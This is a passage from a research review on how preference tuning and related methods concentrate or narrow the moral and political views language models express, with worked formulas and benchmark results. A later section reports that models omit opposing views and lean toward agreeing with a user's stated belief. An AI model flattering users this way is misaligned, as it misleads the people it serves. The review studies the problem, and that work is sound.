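where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for view A by the formula for view B removes Z:

tuned odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Suppose training has found the best balance between views A and B. Moving a little more probability from B to A would increase the reward in proportion to the reward gap, but it would also increase the penalty, by an amount that grows with how far the odds have already shifted. The two increases cancel when the log odds have shifted by exactly β times the gap.

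Annotators' preferences determine the gap between the rewards of A and B. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer A to B with probability exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]. The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer A to B. If 55 percent prefer A, it is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The table shows A's share of the tuned model's answers when the starting model gives A and B equally often.

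| Annotators preferring A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In every cell, the annotators determine which opinion the model moves toward, and β determines how concentrated its opinions become. β works mathematically like sampling temperature. If the model starts out evenly split, a β of 10 sharpens the annotators' split in the same way that a temperature of 0.1 sharpens a model's probabilities. But a user with access to the temperature setting can raise it again, whereas training changes the model itself.

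The result also depends on how often the starting model chooses A. If it already chooses A 55 percent of the time, a β of 1 raises that share to about 60 percent, because the same majority in effect counts twice. If it chooses A only 20 percent of the time, the same annotators' preferences raise the share to 23 percent at a β of 1 and to 65 percent at a β of 10.

The values of β in the table are not extreme. Xiao and colleagues, discussed next, ran experiments at 1, 2 and 10, and GX-Chen and colleagues use 1,000 as an example of a weak penalty. But comparing β between projects is risky because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

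The formula applies to individual replies, whereas a view's share is the total for all the replies that express it. If every reply favouring A earned the same reward, and likewise for B, the odds calculation would hold exactly for views. Real rewards vary within each view, and when β is large, the few highest-scoring replies make up most of its total. A view could then end up with the larger share because some replies arguing for it are unusually well written, even if annotators had no preference between the views.

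### Preference collapse and preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper begins with an example in which annotators split 51 to 49 and the training objective has no penalty. The model then always gives the majority's answer, because putting any probability on the other answer would lower its average reward.

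To make a model's probabilities equal the annotators' preferences, a property called preference matching, training must add a bonus of −ln(p) to the reward for each answer, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. No other bonus works, apart from versions with added terms that don't affect the solution. Rarer answers get a larger bonus, and the average bonus is the entropy of the model's answers. When annotators split 55/45, giving the reward and the entropy equal weight yields exactly 55/45, whatever the starting model favoured.

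The usual penalty also contains entropy, but it pulls the model towards its starting probabilities as well, and β controls the strength of both. It achieves preference matching across questions only if β is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided. Suppose the starting model favours A by 99 to 1, while 70 percent of annotators prefer B. At a β of 1, the tuned model still gives A about 98 percent of the time, and at a β of 0.1 it gives B about 98 percent of the time. This happens even with a perfect reward model, and Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other standard divergences doesn't remove the problem.

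Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes opinion to concentrate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes it to the KL penalty, which controls two things with one setting, and proposes controlling them separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes the resulting pressure. In the 51/49 case, collapse is total without a penalty, which supports the second paper's account of where the pressure comes from. The 99/1 case supports the first paper's explanation of why adjusting the usual penalty is an inadequate remedy.

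Xiao and colleagues assume in their proof that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best solution. For the result to show a match with people's preferences, the reward model must also reflect those preferences accurately. The researchers propose preference matching only for questions that have no single correct answer, so a model would not have to repeat popular errors.

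Their evidence that collapse occurs in practice is weaker than the proof. They generated two replies to each of many prompts and found that Llama 2 7B usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were less lopsided. They suggest that length may be the reason, because a text's probability shrinks with every token. Two replies of different lengths can therefore have very different probabilities even if the model is equally likely to express either view. The result concerns pairs of texts, so it can't show that the model's moral opinions were equally lopsided.

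Preference matching was also hard to implement. When the researchers applied it directly to a small model, OPT-1.3B, the model stopped writing natural sentences. This happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and an objective that rewards variety without reference to the starting model gives them some probability. A modified version applied the entropy bonus only to text that was reasonably likely under the starting model. With Llama 2 7B at a β of 1, this reduced a measure of the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The average reply also grew from 108 tokens to 254, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. That entropy appears to be an average per token, so the longer replies could still vary more overall. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the method restored a range of views.

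### When training works perfectly

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that narrowing comes from the training objective itself rather than from faulty training. They treat the solution formula as a target distribution that training moves the model towards. When the penalty is weak, this target puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer, because probability rises exponentially with reward. An algorithm that followed the objective more faithfully would therefore make the model's answers more concentrated.

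If A and B receive the same reward, the formula leaves their odds unchanged at every β, so a 90/10 split stays 90/10. Preference tuning doesn't cause this imbalance, but weakening the penalty can't correct it. The split may come from the pretraining text or from the examples the model imitated before preference tuning.

"Designed to collapse" fairly describes those settings, but not every objective with this form. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a suitable reward can make the same formula reproduce a chosen mixture exactly. The reward has to be positive for answers that the starting model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. For example, turning an 80/20 split into 55/45 at a β of 10 requires the less common view to score 0.12 higher than the more common one. An ordinary reward model can't supply this correction because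 its score for an answer doesn't depend on how often the starting model gives that answer.

These arguments describe where training would end if it ran to completion. In practice, developers stop early, and chance affects which way the model shifts. Suppose a model divided 50/50 between two views, A and B, generates ten answers, six of them for A, and then trains on them. It shifts towards 60/40 and draws its next batch from the shifted probabilities, so later batches don't tend to return it to 50/50. A shift towards B was just as likely, so A's expected share is still 50 percent, but reaching 60/40 in either direction lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97.

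In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model repeatedly imitates its own samples, with no difference in reward between them, sampling noise lowers entropy on average under certain conditions, although a single step can raise it. They argue that the same effect contributes to collapse in reinforcement learning. Opinion can concentrate in this way even without a majority among the annotators, and which view benefits is a matter of chance.

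### What pooling annotators leaves out

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when the people who judged it disagreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affected the judgements but is missing from the training data "hidden context", such as an annotator's identity or the standard they applied.

Suppose ten people compare two replies about assisted dying. Eight slightly prefer a brisk reply to a careful one and would rate the difference at +1. The other two are disabled, find that the brisk reply treats lives like theirs as not worth living, and would rate the difference at −20. The average is −3.2, so on this scale the careful reply is better for the group as a whole. But the data record only that 80 percent preferred the brisk reply. This gives the brisk reply a reward advantage of ln 4, or about 1.39. If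 the model was equally likely to give either reply before tuning, then at a β of 10 it becomes about a million times as likely to give the brisk one. Changing the −20 to −1 or −2,000 would not change this result, because the comparisons don't record how strongly anyone felt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. They also prove that no method can always recover average strength of preference from comparisons alone, however many it collects. Comparisons do reflect average strength in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. Ignoring intensity also sometimes helps, because a system that gave full weight to the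 strongest feelings could be dominated by a small group of extremists.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, Bradley-Terry training on pooled preferences ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

The Borda count can favour a compromise that few people would choose first. Suppose 45 percent of annotators want to ban assisted dying, 35 percent want it available to any adult, and 20 percent want it only for the terminally ill. If both larger groups rank the terminally ill option second, and the smallest group splits evenly on its second choice, the terminally ill option wins.

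| View | First choice | Borda count | Tuned share, β = 1 | Tuned share, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill only | 20% | 0.60 | 43% | 93% |
| Ban | 45% | 0.50 | 33% | 6% |
| Any adult | 35% | 0.40 | 25% | under 1% |

The last two columns come from fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these preferences, starting with answers split evenly among the three views. Pooling the preferences gives the moderate view the highest reward even though it has the fewest first choices, and a large β then concentrates the answers on it. A model can therefore take the moderate position nearly every time even when most of its annotators prefer another view.

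Distributional pluralism would require the model to match the distribution of first choices, 20/45/35. Even the column for a β of 1, which satisfies Xiao and colleagues' definition of preference matching, is far from that distribution, because the definition requires a match with the reward model, which has already lost the information about who holds which view.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one. On a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the text could explain 53% of the variation, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method can evidently detect that annotators applied different standards, but the experiment didn't test whether it can detect different moral outlooks, which may be harder to infer from the text.

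### Who judges, and a taste for familiar text

The direction of tuning depends on who the annotators are, and the roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were not a representative sample of any public. Increasingly, AI models do the annotating instead of people. According to Karouzos and colleagues, GPT models judged some of the about 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. *Value Drifts* notes that widely used preference datasets often contain AI-written answers scored by an existing reward model, and warns that such data may not capture the diversity of human values.

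An AI judge can pass on the concentration of opinion produced by its own training. Suppose 55 percent of human annotators prefer A, and a model tuned on their preferences favours A 88 percent of the time. If that model then labels the data for a second model, preferring A at the same rate, the reward gap grows from 0.2 to 2.0. At a β of 10, the second model gives A essentially every time, even though the human annotators were almost evenly divided.

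Human judges may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on probability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

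The reward can be modelled as an answer's real merit plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Putting this into the RLHF solution raises that probability to the power 1 + αβ, where β is the weight on reward relative to staying close to the starting model. If two answers have equal merit and the starting model favours one by 60 to 40, an α of 0.57 and a β of 10 would make the split about 94 to 6. This can happen even if annotators don't agree with the more common answer, as long as they find it slightly easier to read or more like what they expected.

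Typicality bias makes it harder to separate the effects of the data from those of the objective, because the data add to the concentration and the starting model determines its direction. In GX-Chen and colleagues' case of equal rewards, a 60/40 split stays at 60/40, but with typicality bias, answers of equal merit no longer receive equal rewards.

The 94 percent figure illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for moral questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since a clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one. And a minority opinion in conventional prose could have a higher probability per token than a popular opinion in odd prose. The bias might then narrow the style of replies but not the range of opinions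 they express.

### Which stage moves stances

The theory predicts strong concentration wherever annotators prefer one stance to another. *Value Drifts* provides the most direct evidence on whether real preference data contain such a pattern. It tracks Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Each saved version of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing.

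Training a model to imitate example answers quickly moved its stances toward those in the examples. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, 72 percent of the sampled examples on these topics have neutral answers. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, 67 percent of the relevant examples are supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and barely changed its share of neutral ones.

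Neither dataset's creators intended to teach a position on immigration. The researchers suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, one company's preference tuning can set the default stance of another developer's model through imitation alone. Most of Olmo 3's loss of variety also happened during imitation, which fits this account.

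Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in a much larger system. For an informal 2026 update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released models. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating on programming tasks and other safety-related behaviour. The tests didn't measure moral opinions, and the team warns against assuming that other model families work the same way.

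Preference tuning followed imitation training. *Value Drifts* describes its effect with standard datasets as minimal, but not all of the paper's figures are small. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI-judged answers. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is a relative of DPO whose objective does not include the starting model.

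| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate change | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

PPO, SimPO and DPO all reduced neutrality, by as much as 24 points. PPO and SimPO moved the model towards support, while DPO moved it mostly towards opposition on immigration and climate change. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same best solution, so at least one of them must have stopped well short of it or learned a different reward from the same data. The direction in which tuning shifts opinion therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

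A reward model that leaned towards support could explain why PPO shifted that way on all three topics. The reward model can acquire such a lean from its annotators or from its own errors in generalizing to new answers, and either kind affects the policy in the same way. Even a lean equivalent to a 51/49 preference matters when β is large. But the researchers report only the tuned models' stances, not the reward model's scores, so this is only one possible explanation.

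The formula predicts the smaller shifts for standard preference data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in length, tone or style. The reward gap between stances is then close to zero, so tuning hardly changes their odds.

To create a real gap, the researchers had another model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts, then labelled either all the supportive answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. On immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when opposing answers were preferred. SimPO raised support by 15 points. PPO hardly changed support in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty let PPO move the model further, as the formula predicts.

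With DPO, by contrast, the settings that should have let the model move furthest from its starting point produced the smallest changes. One likely reason is that DPO also scales its corrections by the strength of the penalty, so a weak penalty means small steps, and a run of fixed length may end long before the model reaches the concentrated solution. The formula describes the end point of training, but a released model may be anywhere on the way to it.

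These experiments average stances over all the questions on a topic, so they are better evidence about the direction of opinion than about its concentration. Suppose a model supports immigration in 60 percent of its replies to each question. After tuning, the model might always support immigration on 60 percent of the questions and always oppose it on the rest. The average would still be 60 percent, so *Value Drifts* would record no change, even though the model would now take the same stance every time it was asked the same question.

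## Whether the range of views moves into a single answer

Preference tuning can make each answer cover more views while making the answers more alike. If annotators prefer a reply that explains why people disagree about assisted dying to one that simply argues for it, tuning makes the explanatory reply more likely. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, nearly every reply becomes explanatory. Sorensen and colleagues thought that RLHF might promote Overton pluralism in this way, to the extent that users like such replies.

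In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) respond to the narrowing claim mainly by arguing that a tuned model repeats itself from one answer to the next because each long answer combines points that the base model spreads across several. To test this, they compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on two sets of questions. ConflictingQA has 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The other set has 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history.

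The chat model repeated itself more than the base model. On ConflictingQA, the average vocabulary overlap between two replies to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means both replies used exactly the same words. But the chat model's replies were also about 11 times as long.

To find out what the chat model had dropped, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how much of the information in each of five base replies a chat reply covered, and how helpful each base reply was. On the open-ended questions, the base replies that the chat reply covered least tended to be unhelpful, and it usually covered the content of the helpful ones.

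GPT-4 also sorted the replies to ConflictingQA into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's presented both sides. The chat model's five replies to a question fell into the same category more often than the base model's. By this measure, tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

The base model could already write replies like the chat model's. The researchers gave it example answers from the chat model and a summary of the reply they wanted, then took the closest of its five attempts. That attempt overlapped with the chat model's reply about as much as the chat model's replies overlapped with one another (0.33 versus 0.34 on the open-ended questions). Tuning seems to have made one of the base model's many styles the default.

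This is a good reason not to infer a loss of views from repetitive replies or low entropy alone, but it is weaker evidence that no views disappeared. A base model's reply of just "No, it's wrong" expresses a view, but a judge would probably rate it unhelpful, so its loss wouldn't count against the chat model. The study also used small models from 2023, and many of its questions concern facts. Lake and colleagues add that they couldn't detect views that the base model lacked.

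### Two sides and many views

The label "both" does not record how a reply treats the two sides. A reply on assisted dying could open with four paragraphs on patient autonomy, give half a sentence to the pressure on disabled people, and conclude that the law should change. GPT-4 could reasonably label that reply "both". If the model wrote it every time, the order, emphasis and verdict would favour the same side in every conversation. The label also does not record whether a reply includes a third view.

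*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing measures of Overton pluralism are based on how many values a reply covers or whether people agree with it, not on which topics it leaves out. Its method tracks which themes become more or less prominent.

Concessions also make it harder to count the views a reply supports. The sentence "Critics fear abuse, but safeguards prevent it" mentions an objection only to dismiss it. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit discussions and the debating site Kialo, found that language models misclassify concessions and overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. An AI judge that makes these errors could count a dismissed objection as a view the reply supports.

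Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people how well models' replies represented their views. They consider yes-or-no questions too unrealistic for a benchmark, so OvertonBench uses open questions, 15 about politics and 45 about values in everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The 1,208 American participants each rated eight models' replies to three questions. A reply covers a view if the people who hold that view give the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them.

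A model that covered every view would score 1, and one that covered exactly one view per question would score 0.169. The eight models scored from 0.350 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.417 (DeepSeek V3). When their replies were combined, at least one covered a group's view in 69 percent of cases. Coverage rises partly because eight replies give each group eight chances to have its view covered, but the increase still suggests that several different answers reach people whom any single answer misses.

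The results for individual questions are starker. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six views on gun control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of the nine views on the death penalty, and only about 3 percent of participants held either of them.

These replies didn't necessarily omit the other views. The rating depends on how much of the reply matches the participant's opinion, as well as whether that opinion appears, so someone who firmly supports stricter gun laws may feel only half represented by a reply that gives both sides equal space. Stray and colleagues found that both sides approved of short two-sided replies, but people can approve of a reply because it is fair without feeling that it represents them.

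The scores also depend on how finely the method divides opinion. About 60 people answered each question, and the grouping procedure allowed groups of one. On diversity programmes, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 because it covered one of four views. Only one participant (1.7 percent) held that view, but the main score gives this person as much weight as the largest group.

Weighting each view by its support avoids this and raises the scores to between 0.43 and 0.53. But a model that covered just the most popular view on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view don't all agree on whether a reply represents it.

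The two studies are compatible. Lake and colleagues show that a single answer from a tuned model covers more sides than a single answer from a base model, but OvertonBench shows that most groups still don't recognise their view in a tuned model's answer. OvertonBench didn't test base models, so it can't show whether people would find their views more easily in a collection of base-model replies.

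### Why broader coverage might look partisan

The earlier correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality uses only the 15 political questions. With seven models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true correlation could be positive.

If the relation is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a reply containing several views can strike readers as biased. Another is that people feel represented by replies that agree with them. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions, and the earlier study of slant ranked it the second most slanted model. On gun control, it was the only model to cover the 61 percent of participants who wanted stricter laws. In the paper's example on carbon emissions, its reply represents only the majority, who favour regulation. Taking a popular side more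 openly could therefore make a model both gain coverage and look slanted.

That explanation is incomplete, because o4-mini also covered six of the nine views on the death penalty, more than any other model. But on the 45 questions about everyday values, it had the lowest weighted score of the eight models. Any trade-off between coverage and neutrality may be specific to American party politics.

### When the user has already taken a side

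The questions in ConflictingQA and OvertonBench don't reveal what the user thinks. In ordinary conversation, people often give their opinion along with the question. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* used a method called PluralEval to test the effect of stating that opinion.

The researchers collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. They split the comments into single opinions, grouped similar ones and summarized each group as a view. They asked models to list a fixed number of opinions people might hold about the subject, and an AI judge checked which of the Reddit views appeared in each list. The lists included fewer of these views when the prompt revealed the user's belief, because the models left out opposing views.

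This happened even though the prompt asked for a range of opinions. The user's belief also affected the models' estimates of what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two opinions about a personal conflict got more Reddit votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when the user stated no belief and 71.2 percent when the user stated one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

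The researchers told the paper's reviewers that the judge agreed with people on 80 percent of a sample of 100 matches, and that most of its errors were lenient, such as treating two related but different opinions as the same. Leniency should inflate coverage both with and without a stated belief, so it should affect the absolute scores more than the fall in coverage. Relying on Reddit threads is another limit because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection method captures.

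PluralEval didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so we can't attribute the fall to preference tuning from its results, but there is a plausible mechanism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes a formal result that tuning pushes a model towards agreement when replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. The same annotators could then reward both a balanced answer to a neutral question and a flattering answer to a loaded one.

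### Training a model to cover more views

If annotators' preferences don't reliably produce answers that cover a range of views, developers could reward that coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* did this with four small models. Its training data pair everyday situations with lists of perspectives, which AI models wrote and people then reviewed. The researchers removed duplicates and had an AI model add perspectives until each situation had at least five.

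Each model learned to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. Most of the reward depended on the share of reference perspectives that the list matched. Each item could match only one reference, so that a vague sentence could not earn credit several times. A smaller reward favoured perspectives that differed from one another. Without this smaller reward, the replies kept getting longer, which the researchers interpret as the model inflating its coverage by writing more.

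The table compares the trained models with the same models when a prompt asked for several perspectives. The first test uses situations like those in training, and an AI classifier scores out of 100 how far the replies express the reference perspectives. The second is an adapted version of OvertonBench, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores from 0 to 1.

| Model | First test, prompted | First test, trained | OvertonBench, prompted | OvertonBench, trained |
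|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |

Training raised scores by 72 to 115 percent on the first test but by only 8 to 27 percent on OvertonBench, where people had supplied the views. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, with prompting alone, scored below all four trained models on the first test (39.2) but above all of them on OvertonBench (0.441). The trained models seem to have learned mainly the kinds of perspective in their training data, though some of the improvement carried over to OvertonBench.

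Even the OvertonBench gains depend on an AI judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had proposed using one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 between its scores and human scores. But for each comparison, they replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven, so most of the ranking was bound to agree. The rank correlation between the paper's eight predicted scores and the eight human scores is only about 0.26, or 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge placed first and people placed seventh.

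The same judge also scored newer models. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the 11 models. These scores are consistent with coverage remaining low in later models, but the order of the models shouldn't be given much weight.

### Deliberate balance and false balance

Some of the sameness in tuned models' replies is intentional. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, lists two relevant rules, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, which a user's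 instructions can override. Under the Spec, models should therefore be even-handed by default and, on request, offer something close to steerable pluralism.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It mostly sets out considerations for the model to weigh together, apart from a few things that Claude should never do. Anthropic has given more specific directions on politics in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that these include avoiding unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, using neutral terms, and being able to describe opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Someone passes this test if people who hold a view can't tell that the person describing it doesn't share it.

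A model that followed such rules perfectly would rarely give a verdict on abortion, and its stance would have almost no entropy. That would not be a failure of training, although users would still get the same answer every time. Even when a model gives no opinion, the rules leave open which views it includes and which it puts first.

Tests of even-handedness don't settle this either, because a model can treat the two main parties alike while ignoring everyone else. In Anthropic's own evaluation, as reported by Fortune, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Graders also disagree about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one of them merely sounded helpful and neutral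 without doing what the user had asked.

The opposite worry is false balance. Lake and colleagues count it as a gain in pluralism when a reply presents both sides on whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, but most scientists would call that a worse answer than "no". A model should say when evidence settles a question, even if many people disagree.

Moral questions are harder, because the number of people who hold a view doesn't show whether it is right. Giving equal space to all three views on assisted dying would devote a third of the reply to a view that 10 percent of people hold. Dividing the space by popularity would leave that view perhaps one sentence, too little to explain its reasons. Stating how many people hold each view corrects a false impression of popularity, but it doesn't show which arguments are strong.

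Many disputes also mix facts with values. The death penalty debate, for example, includes the factual question of whether executions deter murder and the moral question of whether the state may kill a murderer. A model can plainly report the evidence on the first and might still set out several positions on the second. A reply that treats the whole subject as a matter of opinion wrongly leaves weak factual claims unchallenged.

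Declining to take a side can also mislead. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) considers users who have said they intend to do something potentially harmful. If a model discusses the plan without judging it, the user may take the reply as approval, so the paper counts an explicit stance as the better result on these prompts. Neutrality that suits a question about abortion law could be the wrong response to someone who plans to read a partner's private messages and asks how to bring up what they find.

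## Whether the missing views can still be called up on request

A tuned model that always gives the same answer to a moral question may still be able to argue for other answers. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products by default but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. Conversely, a model whose default answers vary may still fail to take a side that a user requests. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default collapse from steerability loss, in which a model stops following instructions to take up another perspective.

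### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models to take one side, to test whether the training that narrows a model's default answers also makes it harder to steer. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students reviewed. Each question has two answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on differences between countries. One question offers a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open, which sets predictability against comfort with uncertainty. Other dimensions set personal choice against loyalty to a group, or deference to leaders against equal standing.

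The researchers used SFT on three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. For each dimension, they trained one copy of the model towards each end, which makes 12 runs. They held back all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

Each held-out question appeared in three forms. The default form mentioned no perspective. In the steering form, the model was told to answer according to a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and in a separate prompt, according to the opposite principle. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. In the recognition form, the model had to identify which of the two answers better matched a stated principle, without being told to adopt it, and again had to be right for both principles. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with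 SFT, and its last row describes a repair discussed below.

| Llama 3.1 | Takes the trained side by default | Steerable both ways | Recognizes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The first figure is 50 percent by design, because every dimension has one run in each direction. Steerability fell quickly, to 27 percent after 48 training steps, about a tenth of the first pass through the data. The results were nearly the same for work and family, subjects that the training had left out. The model evidently learned to favour one value in general, not just to repeat particular answers. The curves for the other two models moved in the same directions.

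The difference between default answers and steerability was clearest with DPO. Default answers became almost completely one-sided at every setting of β (a higher β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model). But steerability stayed above 80 percent at a β of 0.5 and fell below 25 percent at a β of 20. Two models can therefore give the same one-sided answers by default but differ widely in how often they take the other side on request.

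With RLHF, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52 percent at a β of 5 to 69 percent at 20 and about 90 percent at 50. It stayed between 86 and 96 percent at higher values. In multiple choice, steerability and recognition fell during training at every β, and they fell faster at larger values.

The researchers also trained reward models on mixed preferences by flipping the labels on 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. At a β of 1,000, the default took the majority side 92 percent of the time with no labels flipped, 93 percent with 25 percent flipped, and 70 percent with 45 percent flipped.

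Most of the dissent in the 75/25 runs had disappeared before reinforcement learning began. Each question had only one label, so the reward models' training data contained no disagreement between annotators about the same question. The models learned the general lean and scored the majority's side higher on at least 83 percent of questions, including ones outside their training data. The 55/45 reward models were close to chance, with a typical gap of 0.01 or less between the scores of the two answers. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would have a gap of 0.20, which is why the RLHF formula predicts a default far more extreme than 70 percent for a 55/45 split.

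### When the models answer in their own words

All this training used multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues also asked for a few sentences instead of offering answer options, and had an AI judge rate each reply from 1 to 7. A 4 means the reply is balanced, and a 7 means it fully agrees with the side the model was trained to take, or with the requested side when the prompt named one.

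One-sided SFT moved Llama's default score from 4.0 to 6.1, so the narrowing also appeared in prose. The model's ability to argue on request for the side that training had opposed weakened much less, with its score falling from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end. At one late checkpoint, it chose the trained side's option on almost every multiple-choice question regardless of the instruction, but its prose still leaned towards the requested side, at 4.89. A multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that the model could no longer express the other view.

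The effect of β also changed with the format. In prose, the RLHF models trained with a strong penalty were the least steerable, scoring 5.38 at a β of 1,000 compared with 4.31 at a β of 10. This conflicts with the simple account that weaker regularization reduces steerability more. The low-β models may have been damaged in some other way, since at a β of 10 they gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13 percent, and the judge rejected about three in ten of their written replies as malformed.

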